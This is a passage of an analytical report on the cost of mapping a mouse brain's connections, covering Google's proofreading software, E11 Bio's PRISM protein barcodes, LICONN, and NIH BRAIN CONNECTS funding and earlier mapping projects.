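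Google's team tested the system on a block of mouse cortex in which people had already corrected every neuron fragment by hand. The system left 0.79 errors per millimetre of axon. The team calculates that this would make proofreading a whole mouse brain up to 84 times as fast as Wellcome estimated.

SHAPE learns from hand-corrected neurons, which are scarce, so Rieger and colleagues built MoGen, a model that generates artificial pieces of neuron. They trained it on examples from the same cortex and used its output for a tenth of the "implausible" shapes in SHAPE's training set. Errors fell by 4.4 percent, from 0.79 to 0.76 per millimetre. More artificial data did not help. When they trained SHAPE on artificial data alone, its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, dropped from 94 percent to 67 percent.

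In their post for Google, *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) translate the 4.4 percent into 157 person-years saved on a mouse brain. The calculation divides 300,000 person-years by 84 to get about 3,570, then takes 4.4 percent of that. Starting from Wellcome's 100,000 instead gives a saving of 52 person-years and leaves fewer than 1,200 person-years of work.

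A whole brain may take more work than this. SHAPE was trained on axons from the same block it was tested on, so the result does not show how well it would work on other regions or on worse images. The time allowed per error also looks short. Rieger and colleagues say that a cubic millimetre would contain millions of errors, so a brain 500 times that size would contain at least a billion, and 3,570 person-years would allow less than half a minute for each.

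Proofreaders at Janelia, the research campus behind the male fly map, appear to work more slowly. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) equate attaching 200,000 loose fragments by hand with four proofreader-years, or about two and a half minutes per fragment. At that speed, correcting a billion errors would take about 20,000 person-years. This estimate relies on fly data and only one kind of repair, but it suggests that the true gain could be several times smaller than 84, unless the mouse map's makers leave many errors uncorrected.

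Leaving some errors uncorrected may be sensible. Huang and colleagues trained a model on people's decisions while proofreading the male fly, then used it to rank and automate the remaining repairs. In one workflow, it would have delivered 90 percent of the value for 20 percent of the cost. When the system attached 200,000 fragments on its own, the share of the fly's connections captured in the map rose by 1.3 percentage points. The price of a connectome therefore depends heavily on how complete it has to be, and a map for comparing the broad layout of circuits could be much cheaper than one for simulating them.

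Researchers have also tried proofreading with general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tested several of them on questions based on hand-corrected mouse and fly data. They scored 75 to 85 percent on split errors but did poorly at recognizing merge errors, and they performed worse than human experts. Those models are now at least a year old, so current ones could probably score at least as high.

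A specialized model did better a few months later. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, collected more than 716,000 expert decisions about splits and merges in mouse, human, zebrafish and fly data. They trained one model on three-dimensional shapes and EM images, and report that it matches human accuracy across species. Its confidence estimates are also reliable, so a team could accept the high-confidence answers and send people only the doubtful ones. But a map built from a billion decisions at 99 percent accuracy would still contain ten million mistakes, some of them merges that join large cells together.

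Even with the new software, checking and annotating a fly's neurons takes years of human effort, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*.

### What is left of the 2023 estimate

The table below recalculates the bill for different cuts in proofreading, leaving the other steps at their 2023 price and excluding storage.

| Proofreading becomes | Proofreading cost | Total cost | Proofreading's share |
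|---|---|---|---|
| No cheaper | $7–21 billion | $8.1–22.1 billion | 86–95% |
| 10 times cheaper | $0.7–2.1 billion | $1.8–3.2 billion | 39–66% |
| 84 times cheaper | $0.08–0.25 billion | $1.2–1.4 billion | 7–19% |
| Free | nothing | $1.1 billion | none |

If Google's factor of 84 holds for a whole brain, the main costs are segmentation, imaging and storage rather than proofreading. Better proofreading software does not lower those costs, and it may raise one of them, since PATHFINDER's search takes a lot of computing. If the real factor is nearer 10, the map costs $2 billion to $3 billion and proofreading is still about half of that.

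This weakens Payne's 2024 argument for a separate technical route such as E11 Bio's protein barcodes, which he presented mainly as a way to remove the 95 percent. Software that works on ordinary EM images may now remove most of that without barcodes, so a rival method has to make imaging and segmentation cheaper or provide molecular information that EM lacks. There is still a good case for funding one as insurance, because the factor of 84 comes from one small block of cortex.

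### Later estimates, and who made them

Newer estimates are far lower, but most assume that proofreading is close to solved. In December 2024, Payne thought the 100-fold cut was possible within five years, which would bring the 2023 range down to $80–220 million. He added that after a project had paid for development and microscopes, each further mouse brain might cost tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps $10 million. Those two figures come from blog posts by his former colleagues Marblestone and Rodriques, and the title of Rodriques's post makes the $10 million conditional on eliminating proofreading.

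Schons (2026) gives two estimates for the cost of a first mouse connectome. Early in his essay, he puts it at $100 million over about five years, thanks to expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. Later, he puts it in the low hundreds of millions, with further copies in the tens of millions, assuming proofreading will be "basically automated" in the coming years. The second estimate is easier to defend. By simple scaling, he puts a first human connectome at about $100 billion.

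The agreement between Payne and Schons is weaker evidence than it looks. Schons thanks Payne, Marblestone and PATHFINDER's lead developer Michał Januszewski for help with his essay, so his estimate was not independent. Januszewski is more cautious in public. In April 2026 he and Rieger described reconstructing entire mammal brains as "far out of reach", although their tool is the main reason for the lower prices.

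Actual costs so far are less encouraging. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* puts the cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm map and roughly $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, the mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. Schons's lower price of $100 million is about $1.40 per neuron, though mouse neurons are much larger than those of fish. He puts the current cost of proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron for rodents.

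## E11 Bio and protein barcodes

E11 Bio is the focused research organization that works most directly on the proofreading problem. Most teams write better software for greyscale images, but E11 Bio changes the neurons before imaging so that each one makes its own random combination of marker proteins. This combination, called a protein barcode, runs through the whole cell, including the thin branches where software tends to make tracing errors. If a damaged patch of tissue interrupts an axon, the software can search the far side for a piece with the same barcode.

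Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists the organization in Alameda, California. Its method is called PRISM (Protein-barcode Reconstruction via Iterative Staining with Molecular annotations). Payne announced PRISM in December 2024, along with a plan to map a whole mouse brain within five years. Park, Sheridan and colleagues published the full method and a pilot study in September 2025 in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*.

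Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, compare a greyscale brain image to a black-and-white subway map, on which it is hard to tell the lines apart after they cross. Neuroscientists have already used fluorescent proteins to colour neurons, which helps, but these give only a few hundred distinguishable hues. Barcodes made of DNA or RNA can distinguish far more cells, but they do not fill a cell, so they cannot show its shape. Protein barcodes are meant to distinguish many cells and also show their shapes.

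### How PRISM works

PRISM uses 18 versions of one protein. Each version is green fluorescent protein (GFP), which spreads readily through a neuron, plus a short tag that one particular antibody binds to. A neuron either has a given version or lacks it, so Park and colleagues call the versions "protein bits". They mixed the DNA for all 18, packaged it into harmless viruses, each carrying one version, and injected the viruses into the hippocampus of year-old mice. Each infected neuron picked up a random selection of tags. The team waited at least three weeks for the proteins to build up and spread, then killed the mice and removed their brains.

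Technicians then cut the brain into slices 50 microns thick and expand them fivefold in a gel, so that each point in the image covers 35 by 35 by 80 nanometres of the original tissue. The quality of sodium acrylate, the gel's main ingredient, varied so much between suppliers that chemists at the Francis Crick Institute in London made their own.

A light microscope can separate only a few colours at a time, so the team reads the tags in batches. They apply antibodies for a few tags, take images, strip the antibodies off in a detergent solution at 80°C and start again with the next few. They also stain one of the tags in every round so that the software has a fixed pattern for lining up the images. Payne and colleagues report seven of these rounds, while Park and colleagues report eight stripping cycles and twelve rounds of imaging. Part of the difference is probably because the team split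 some cycles into two imaging sessions. Each cycle needs two overnight incubations and five or six hours of stripping, so eight cycles take more than two weeks. The finished image has 23 channels, 18 for the tags and five for proteins that occur naturally at synapses.

The raw barcode signal is noisy and has gaps, so a neural network trained on hand-traced neurons estimates each tag's average strength across a neuron and fills in that value at every point. The segmentation software did no better with all 18 raw channels than with a single channel that averaged them. With the network's enhanced channels, the error score fell by about 30 percent.

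Segmentation then combines shape and barcode. For each pair of nearby image points, one network estimates from shapes and boundaries whether both belong to the same neuron, and another compares their barcodes. The software multiplies the two scores, so it joins points only when both scores support it. This leaves many neurons in pieces by design, because a barcode can repair a false split more easily than a false merge. A fragment of two merged neurons has a blend of their barcodes and may match neither neuron.

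Last, the software calculates an average barcode for each fragment, finds fragments whose ends lie within about 10 microns of each other, and joins those whose barcodes match.

### What the pilot found

The pilot covered about 10 million cubic microns of mouse hippocampus, or 0.01 cubic millimetres. At a thickness of 50 microns, that volume would be a patch roughly 450 microns square, so it appears to fit in a single slice.

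Park and colleagues tested the software against neurons that people had traced. Their main measure, normalized run length, is the error-free run length as a share of the longest possible run.

| Step | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding barcodes to segmentation | Normalized run length | 0.046 | 0.18 |
| | Edits needed | 1,466 | 690 |
| Rejoining pieces by barcode (smaller test region) | Normalized run length | 0.446 | 0.610 |
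| | False-split error score | 0.144 | 0.057 |
| | False-merge error score | 0.010 | 0.029 |

Segmentation raised run length about fourfold and roughly halved the number of corrections. Rejoining the pieces cut the false-split score by 60 percent but nearly tripled the false-merge score, which had been very low. That is a good trade-off in a small region, but false merges can chain together in a large map.

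The headline eightfold gain in run length is hard to reconstruct from these numbers. Payne and colleagues write that rejoining improved all their accuracy measures by a further two- to fourfold, multiplying the fourfold gain from segmentation. But run length in the smaller region rose by a factor of only 1.4, which would make the combined gain about 5.6. The smaller region was also much easier to begin with, so the two results are not directly comparable. The eightfold figure presumably comes from another comparison, and the fourfold gain is better documented.

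The team also used PRISM to detect about 9 million excitatory synapses by finding where a protein from the sending side of a synapse overlaps with one from the receiving side. This is about one synapse per cubic micron, in line with earlier EM estimates. When the software matched these synapses to traced neurons, its results agreed well but not perfectly with those of human annotators (F1 score of 0.85). The team then counted 12,168 synapses on six neurons that people had proofread.

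The pilot also produced a new biological finding. Certain neurons in this part of the hippocampus have large, thorn-shaped synaptic structures, which researchers have mostly studied with EM. The team examined 247 of them and found that neighbours on the same branch tend to be similar in size, with a modest correlation of 0.37. Finding this required data on both the branch's shape and the molecules on it, and standard EM does not show those molecules.

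### Half the neurons had no barcode

The accuracy gains apply only to neurons that the viruses had labelled. Of the 298 cell bodies in the volume, only 146 (49 percent) had any tag, and PRISM cannot trace the rest. Payne and colleagues report that 80 percent of the labelled cells carried a unique barcode, which is about 40 percent of all the cell bodies in the volume.

Mapping a connection requires labels on both of the neurons it joins. If labels reached 49 percent of neurons at random, both neurons would be labelled at only about 24 percent of synapses. The true share may well be lower, since many axons in the hippocampus come from cells elsewhere that the injection might not have reached. Most of the 9 million synapses therefore have a known location but at least one unidentified neuron. The pilot produced a set of traced neurons with synapses marked on them, which is still some way from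 a connectome.

Park and colleagues also compared PRISM with a weak baseline, a greyscale version of the same images made from the GFP that all the tags share. Tracing on the greyscale images reached less than 5 percent of the possible run length. This comparison is the right test of whether barcodes add information, and they clearly do. But it does not show that PRISM traces neurons better than EM with good software. Google's PATHFINDER, which works on EM images in which every cell is visible, would be a far stronger baseline.

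EM maps are also vulnerable to lost slices. In the MICrONS Consortium's cubic-millimetre map of mouse visual cortex, missing slices forced the team to reconstruct parts of the volume separately. Payne and colleagues write that nobody has yet traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions. Barcodes could solve this, because a neuron keeps its barcode on both sides of a gap. In the PRISM pilot, the real gaps were small and came from weak signal or from regions the software had masked out. The team tested larger gaps, of up to hundreds of microns, by simulating missing tissue. If the pilot volume came from one slice, PRISM has not yet followed a neuron from one slice into the next, which it would have to do hundreds of times in a mouse brain.

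### How many barcodes are enough?

Eighteen tags, each either present or absent, allow 2<sup>18</sup> combinations, or 262,143 barcodes excluding the one with no tags. Some combinations are much more common than others.

Suppose each tag appears in 20 percent of cells, independently of the others. Two cells agree on one tag if both have it (0.2 × 0.2) or both lack it (0.8 × 0.8), which gives a chance of 0.68. They agree on all 18 with a probability of

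0.68<sup>18</sup> ≈ 0.00097,

or about 1 in 1,000. For telling two random cells apart, 262,143 possible barcodes are therefore worth about as much as 1,000 equally common ones. If each tag appeared in half the cells instead, the chance of a match would drop to 1 in 262,144.

The pilot did somewhat worse than the simple model predicted. Of the 146 labelled cells, 120 had a unique barcode. Eight barcodes belonged to two cells each, two belonged to three, and one belonged to four. That makes 20 matching pairs out of 10,585, or about 1 in 530. This is probably because the viruses spread unevenly, so some cells received many tags and others only one. In the simple model, the chance of matching another random cell is 1 in 220 for a cell with one tag and 1 in 14,000 for a cell with four. In the pilot, single-tag barcodes accounted for 70 percent of the repeats.

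E11 Bio's best-known number, "100,000 colors", comes from a simulation of a typical injection that labels about a million cells. The simulation predicts about 100,000 different barcodes, so on average ten cells would share each one. Park and colleagues also calculated that PRISM can label about 5,000 cells before half of them are no longer uniquely labelled, compared with about 80 for seven fluorescent colours. By that measure PRISM is 64 times better than older methods. The larger figure of 750 times comes from comparing the number of different barcodes, which is less relevant to tracing.

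A barcode does not have to be unique in the whole brain, because neurons that never come near each other can share one. When the software finds a broken branch, it only has to choose among the loose ends within reach. With 20 candidates, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching by accident, it would find a false partner about 2 percent of the time. Shape and direction can rule out some of those. The real software also compares the strength of each tag, which carries more information than whether the tag is present.

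The number of candidates grows quickly in harder cases. A sphere 10 microns in radius contains about 4,000 excitatory synapses at the density the pilot measured, so fully labelled tissue would be crowded with thin branches. A lost slice is even worse, because every branch that crossed it ends at the gap, and the software might have to choose among thousands of loose ends. Odds of 1 in 1,000 are too poor in that case, which is also where barcodes would be most useful.

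Park and colleagues suggest that going from 18 to 30 tags could give every cell in a mouse brain its own barcode. That works if each tag appears in about half of all cells, which allows a billion roughly equally likely combinations for 70 million neurons. But at the pilot's rate of about 20 percent, the chance of two neurons matching would be about 1 in 106,000, so each neuron would share its barcode with about 660 others. Since those would be scattered across the brain, 30 tags could still be plenty for tracing. Each extra tag adds time, however, because it needs another antibody and another pass of the microscope.

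### LICONN, which needs no barcodes

The Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) and Google have developed a rival light-microscope method called LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics). It stains nearly all the protein in the tissue, so every cell shows up. It then expands the tissue about sixteenfold instead of fivefold, which separates neighbouring branches well enough for Google's software to trace them by shape, much as it does in EM images. The developers used LICONN to reconstruct almost a million cubic microns of mouse cortex. That is only a tenth of the PRISM pilot's volume, but the reconstruction is dense and includes the neurons that PRISM would miss.

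LICONN expands tissue sixteenfold in each direction, which increases the volume to image about 4,100 times, compared with 125 times for PRISM. But PRISM records 23 channels, and 23 times 125 is about 2,900, so the two methods need broadly similar amounts of imaging for the same piece of brain. LICONN, like PRISM, can add molecular information to a map by labelling chosen molecules, including those at synapses.

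Another practical advantage of LICONN is that it doesn't require injecting the animal. PRISM needs a living brain to make the tags for weeks, so it can't be used on a donated human brain. PRISM would also be harder to use on the prairie voles and naked mole-rats that Payne and Marblestone want to map for AI alignment, because researchers would have to deliver the tags throughout the brain of each species.

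The only remaining advantage of barcodes over LICONN is that they offer a way to recognize a neuron on the far side of a gap. Park and colleagues point out that methods which follow a neuron's continuous shape, including LICONN, fail when a slice is lost. This is a good argument, and it makes gap crossing the result to look for in E11 Bio's next dataset, since the pilot tested long gaps only in simulation.

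PRISM and LICONN could also be combined. Payne planned in 2024 to integrate LICONN into PRISM, and Park and colleagues write that a structural stain and greater expansion, neither of which the pilot used, could extend barcode tracing to dense maps. Capturing all 18 tags at LICONN's expansion would take about 19 times as much imaging as LICONN alone, but a team might avoid most of that by reading the barcodes at lower resolution, since the structural stain would already show the outlines.

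PRISM's cost savings are still a forecast. Payne expected expansion and fast light-sheet microscopes to match the resolution and speed of EM at a tenth of the cost, and more efficient software to make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper than Wellcome estimated. These savings matter more now that software has cut the expected cost of proofreading. But the pilot used a confocal microscope, which is slower and more common, and Park and colleagues do not report what their map cost per cubic millimetre.

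### Who pays for it and who uses it

The preprint lists E11 Bio's donors as Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Riley and Susan Bechtel Foundation, the Hearst Foundations and James Fickel, without giving amounts. Fickel founded the Amaranth Foundation, which produced the *NeuroAI for AI Safety* roadmap. Deep Tech Week's *E11 Bio*, an events listing, gives a rough estimate of 11 to 20 employees.

PRISM was a joint effort with university and institute laboratories, which complicates its use as evidence for FROs. Staff at the Crick injected the mice, and scientists in academic labs helped to develop the early methods. Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT paid for its share partly with NIH grants, and the Crick's money came from Cancer Research UK, the UK Medical Research Council and Wellcome, among others. E11 Bio seems to have added the engineering that turned the idea into a working system: a tested set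 of tags, the data pipeline and the segmentation software. FROs are meant to do this kind of work, but the project doesn't show how long the same laboratories would have taken without one.

E11 Bio's *PRISM Technology* links to the DNA for all the tags, the training code, and Volara, an open-source program for processing large microscope images. The raw images, segmentations and training data are free to download, and AWS's *E11bio PRISM* is the public copy of the dataset. However, only academics and nonprofits can order the DNA, and E11 Bio has applied for a patent on the work.

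The partners that E11 Bio names are the laboratories that helped to build PRISM, and no outside group appears to have published a map made with it. A year is a short time for a laboratory to adopt a method with eight staining cycles and four neural networks, so the lack of outside publications isn't strong evidence against PRISM. But E11 Bio presents PRISM as ready for everyday neuroscience, and independent use would be the best evidence of that.

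### The 2024 roadmap, two years on

In his December 2024 roadmap, Payne aimed for roughly tenfold growth each year in both barcode diversity and image volume, and predicted a whole mouse connectome within five years. The prediction is consistent with the growth target, since a mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, or 50,000 times the volume of the pilot, and tenfold annual growth would reach that volume in 4.7 years.

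| End of year | Volume on schedule (cubic millimetres) | Largest released volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.01 | Preview of the pilot |
| 2025 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2026 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2027 | 10 | |
| 2028 | 100 | |
| 2029 | 1,000 (a mouse brain is 500) | |

On this schedule, E11 Bio should be finishing about one cubic millimetre now, which would match the largest EM maps of mammal brain, but nothing it has released is close to that size. In May 2026, the newest entry on E11 Bio's *Latest Blog* was from the previous October. In July, E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* still featured the pilot most prominently, and in August the organization's technology page still pointed to the 2025 preprint. The largest public PRISM dataset therefore appears to be a hundred times smaller than the roadmap implies.

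Barcode diversity also seems to have stalled, at least in public, where the set still has 18 tags. If each tag appears in 20 percent of cells, each tenfold gain in diversity takes about six more tags, so the roadmap implies about 30 tags by the end of 2026.

E11 Bio's releases lag behind its work. Payne showed images from the pilot in December 2024 and promised a preprint for early 2025, but it came out in late September. A volume that E11 Bio imaged this year might not appear until well into 2027. Larger datasets may also be on the way. In November 2026, E11 Bio's *Careers* advertised for someone to keep "petabytes of imaging data" moving from the microscope to finished volumes. At the pilot's resolution, with 23 channels and two bytes per point, a cubic millimetre takes up about half a petabyte, so petabytes would mean several cubic millimetres, or a smaller volume at higher expansion.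 The advertisement might describe a plan rather than existing images, and imaging is only the first step in making a map.

Two other vacancies suggest that E11 Bio's difficulties lie in production. It wanted one scientist to scale up its imaging and another to make its expansion gels perform better and more reproducibly. An FRO should be good at solving such problems, but a forecast of tenfold annual growth can easily underestimate them, because the software may improve that fast while gels, antibodies and microscopes usually don't.

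E11 Bio is now about five years old, the usual lifespan of an FRO, and it is still recruiting. To get back on schedule by the end of 2027, it would have to release a volume a thousand times the pilot's size. If tenfold growth began only now, from the pilot's 0.01 cubic millimetres, PRISM would reach a whole mouse brain in the second half of 2031.

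## Large programmes: NIH BRAIN CONNECTS and the projects before it

If E11 Bio's method scales up, the NIH is the most obvious candidate to pay for a whole-brain map. Its BRAIN Initiative has supported new tools for brain research since 2014 and includes a programme called BRAIN CONNECTS (short for Connectivity Across Scales).

### What BRAIN CONNECTS pays for

The NIH expects the programme to last about ten years. Its latest call for applications, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, reserves the first five years for developing methods, which should by the end be good enough to map entire brains in a five-year follow-on period. So the NIH has promised to develop the ability to map whole brains but has not yet committed to mapping one.

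The standard depends on the species. In mice, a method must trace connections from cell to cell, both locally and across the brain, down to the synapse. In monkeys and humans, it only has to follow axons from one region to another. Such a map can show that a patch of cortex sends fibres to a certain part of the thalamus, but not which cells they contact there. A human "wiring diagram" from BRAIN CONNECTS would therefore be far less detailed than a mouse one.

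In 2023 the NIH announced the first 11 BRAIN CONNECTS awards, worth a projected $150 million over five years. The teams had collaborators at more than 40 universities and institutes.

| Theme | Awards | What the teams are working on |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy of the mouse brain | 5 | Two large centres, two projects on faster or cheaper imaging, and one that links wiring maps to gene activity |
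| Genetic barcodes | 3 | Long-range connections in the marmoset, connections of different cell types across the brain, and synapse-level mapping with a modified rabies virus |
| Imaging of human and monkey brains | 3 | Two centres that trace fibre pathways, and a map of connections in the human brainstem |

The barcodes in the second group are genetic sequences, unlike E11 Bio's proteins. A virus gives each neuron a random sequence, and the neuron carries copies of it down its axon. Researchers then sequence tissue from many parts of the brain. If the same barcode turns up in a cell body in one region and in tissue from another, that neuron's axon must reach the second region. The method shows where an axon ends up but not the route it took. The rabies project relies on the virus's natural ability to cross synapses, so if a barcode spreads from one cell to another, the two were probably connected.

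The imaging teams use new X-ray sources and some of the world's strongest MRI magnets. One of their projects images the brainstem, which contains some of the structures that produce reward signals. This award is the closest to what Marblestone and Payne want for AI alignment, although it maps fibres rather than synapses.

The average award is $13.6 million, less than the cheapest FRO in Marblestone and Gamick's range. The total equals the amount Marblestone and Payne want from Congress to map five whole small-mammal brains, while the NIH expects it to pay for methods and some large test volumes. The comparison is a little unfair, since the NIH is also funding work on primates and set its budget before the recent advances in software. Even so, both figures can be realistic only if an FRO has a much cheaper method than any the NIH is funding.

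### How the laboratories work together

BRAIN CONNECTS uses cooperative agreements, in which NIH staff help to steer the work, whereas the NIH mostly leaves scientists to run ordinary research grants themselves. Each team and an NIH programme officer agree on yearly milestones, including go/no-go criteria. Applicants must also propose measures, including cost and time, that would show whether their method could handle a whole brain.

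The lead scientists sit on a Steering Committee with one vote per project, while NIH staff share a single vote. With the original 11 projects, the NIH would have one vote in 12. The committee sets standards for data and quality that every team must follow. Teams must also show one another their source code and submit data for checking. They keep the primary rights to their data and software. A three-person panel can settle disputes.

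Common standards would be very useful in this field, because E11 Bio and Google, for example, report tracing accuracy in ways that are hard to compare. But the committee also assesses the measures for comparing methods, and its members are the people whose methods are competing. A team with a fast microscope and a high error rate would like speed to count for more. The call allows outside advisers in some cases, which would help.

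The NIH has more power than its one vote on the committee gives it, because it controls the money. It can end an award for poor performance or because the work no longer fits the agency's priorities. The committee has no obvious way to close a weak project and give its budget to a stronger one.

### The Harvard and Allen centres

Two centres are trying to build a complete pipeline for the mouse, from staining the brain to publishing the map.

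| | Harvard | Allen Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Jeff Lichtman | Forrest Collman |
| Synapse-level target | 10 cubic millimetres | Up to 10 cubic millimetres |
| Region | Hippocampal formation | A loop through the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus |
| Does the tissue survive imaging? | No | Yes |
| Award for 2024 | $3.3 million | $5.6 million |
| Ends | August 2028 | August 2028 |

Harvard's team aims to map a fiftieth of the mouse brain. According to its grant summary, NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), the team will first scan a whole brain with X-rays to locate the hippocampal formation, which is important for memory and navigation. They will then cut it into slices that are thicker than usual. A microscope with many electron beams images the surface of a slice, an ion beam shaves off a thin layer, and the cycle repeats until the slice is gone. Thicker slices mean fewer cuts, and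 so fewer places where the software can lose track of an axon. The drawback is that the process destroys the tissue, so nobody can image it again.

The Allen Institute's summary, also titled *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), describes a different approach, in which microscopes send electrons through very thin slices without destroying them. The team plans to slice an entire hemisphere and image all of it at 120-nanometre resolution, enough to see cell bodies but much too coarse for synapses or the thinnest axons. They then plan to image up to 10 cubic millimetres again in full detail. They also want to image slices from several angles to recover depth.

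If the Allen plan works, the institute will have stained and sliced half a mouse brain but imaged only about 4 percent of that half at full resolution. Anyone who later found the money could image the rest without starting again, an advantage not reflected in the volume targets. The chosen loop is also more relevant to AI alignment than the hippocampus, because the basal ganglia are heavily involved in learning from reward.

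If the 2024 awards are typical, the two centres will cost about $45 million over five years, or a little over $2 million per cubic millimetre. At that rate, a whole brain would cost about $1.1 billion, although much of the money is for developing methods that a later project would not have to pay for again.

As of December 2026, both centres have used roughly two-thirds of their time, and neither appears to have published a map anywhere near its target size. The largest published synapse-level maps of mammal brain still cover about a cubic millimetre. The centres may still be on schedule, since imaging comes first and a reconstruction can appear years later. But there is no public evidence yet that either pipeline works at ten times the previous scale.

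Harvard also leads a smaller project, under Aravi Samuel, to make electron microscopy faster and cheaper. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is building the project's image-processing software, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is working on the machine learning. The teams want any neuroscience laboratory to be able to afford connectomics. Making it that affordable may matter as much as producing one very large map.

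Storage could be a problem for all of these teams. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that the MICrONS Consortium mapped took up 1.6 petabytes, according to Zimmer (2025) in the *New York Times*. At that rate a whole mouse brain would need 800 petabytes, well above Schons's figure of 500. The Harvard team expects its images to take up tens of petabytes. That alone could double the contents of the NIH BRAIN Initiative's nine data archives, which total nearly 12 petabytes according to the Initiative's *NIH BRAIN Research Roadmap* (2025).

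### A shrinking budget

BRAIN CONNECTS began in the BRAIN Initiative's best-funded year so far. Congress funds the Initiative partly through the regular budgets of ten NIH institutes (the "base") and partly through the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a different sum for each year up to 2026.

| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
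| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |
| 2027, if the base stays flat | $234 million | nothing | $234 million |

The figures up to 2025 come from NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and the 2026 total comes from the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). When the Cures Act money jumped in 2023, Congress cut the base by $238 million. Congress did not restore the base when the Cures Act money later fell, as the law had scheduled.

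The Cures Act money has ended. If base funding stays flat, the 2027 budget will be 45 percent lower than in 2026 and about a third of what it was in 2023. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organizations are asking for $468 million, which would only return base funding to its 2022 level.

COSSA's *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), from an association of social science societies, reports that the House of Representatives' bill for 2027 rejects the president's proposal to cut the NIH by more than 10 percent. The bill gives the agency $47.3 billion, which is $100 million more than in 2026. But the BRAIN Initiative alone needs another $195 million to avoid a cut, so its funding would fall even if it received the whole increase.

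The NIH has also had trouble spending its budget. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, told Congress that the agency had committed only about 15 percent of its budget for outside research halfway through the 2026 fiscal year. The NIH now pays for some multiyear grants entirely up front, so the same budget covers fewer new ones. This contributed to a 37 percent drop in the number of neuroscience grants in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill*. In January 2026, 13 of the 27 NIH institutes and centres had acting directors, and Walter Koroshetz was about to leave as head of the neurological institute, which handles applications to BRAIN CONNECTS.

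### Whether anyone still plans to map a whole mouse brain

The NIH still aims to map the entire mouse brain, and the entire human brain at lower resolution, through BRAIN CONNECTS. John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative, described these goals in *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, an essay he wrote after the MICrONS papers came out in April 2025, and warned that reaching them would take many years.

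In May 2026 the NIH reissued its call for smaller BRAIN CONNECTS projects. It plans to spend about $10 million in the first year on three to six awards, each lasting up to three years. The remaining deadlines are in February and October 2027. The last group could start no earlier than July 2028, so some of these projects may run until 2031. This means the NIH probably does not intend to close the programme. But the call covers only specialized projects that develop parts of a pipeline, and it has no companion call for new centres. The two mouse centres finish in August 2028, and the NIH has not announced what will follow them.

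The Initiative's 2025 roadmap also suggests that its priorities are changing. It names four areas for future work: shared databases, treatments that target particular brain circuits, human brain research, and NeuroAI (the exchange of ideas between neuroscience and AI). BRAIN CONNECTS appears under databases, as a collection of wiring maps that researchers can search alongside other data. That would make finished maps more useful, but none of the four areas has a whole mouse connectome as its main goal.

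A whole mouse connectome, an official goal that nobody has funded, would also be hard to fit into the budget. If it cost $300 million over five years, in line with the more optimistic recent estimates, it would take $60 million a year, or about a quarter of the $234 million base. If Google's software performs as well on a whole brain as on its test block and nothing else gets cheaper, the map would cost about $1.2 billion and take up the entire base for five years. The NIH would therefore need either a special appropriation from Congress or a partner.

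AI safety has little influence on these decisions. The NeuroAI part of the roadmap calls for AI that is "theoretically grounded, ethically sound, and inherently adaptable", but the roadmap is a planning document. In February 2026 the NIH made brain databases and NeuroAI a "highlighted topic", inviting scientists to propose work through its general grant schemes. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative* (2026) states that a highlighted topic is not a funding call.

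### What earlier projects promised and delivered

Four large projects began early enough to have a record.

| Project | Goal | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICrONS (US) | Record and map a cubic millimetre of cortex, and use the findings to improve machine learning | 2016 to 2025 | About $100 million | Activity and wiring data, with a small share of neurons fully corrected |
| Female fly brain | Map every neuron in the brain | 2013 to 2024 | No single figure | Complete map |
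| Male fly nervous system | Map the brain and nerve cord | Published in 2026 | No single figure | Complete map |
| Human Brain Project (EU) | Simulate a human brain | 2013 to 2023 | About €607 million | Atlases, software and computing services, but no simulation |

**MICrONS** is the most useful precedent, because its sponsor wanted better AI. In the mid-2010s, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, wanted to find out whether studying how brains learn could improve machine learning. It decided to record and map a cubic millimetre of brain. In 1979, Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had used much the same task as his example of what neuroscientists should not bother asking for.

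IARPA paid three teams to try different methods over about five years. The team from Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute and Princeton produced the map. The consortium put its data online in 2021, roughly on schedule, and published the main papers in 2025. More than 100 scientists worked on it, by Zimmer's count.

The map is still unfinished. Proofreaders made over a million edits but thoroughly corrected only about 1,500 neurons. The team had recorded 75,000 neurons in the same tissue, so the corrected ones are at most 2 percent of the neurons in the volume. The NIH is now helping to pay for more proofreading. A programme can therefore announce that it has mapped a volume when only a small share of the neurons have been thoroughly corrected.

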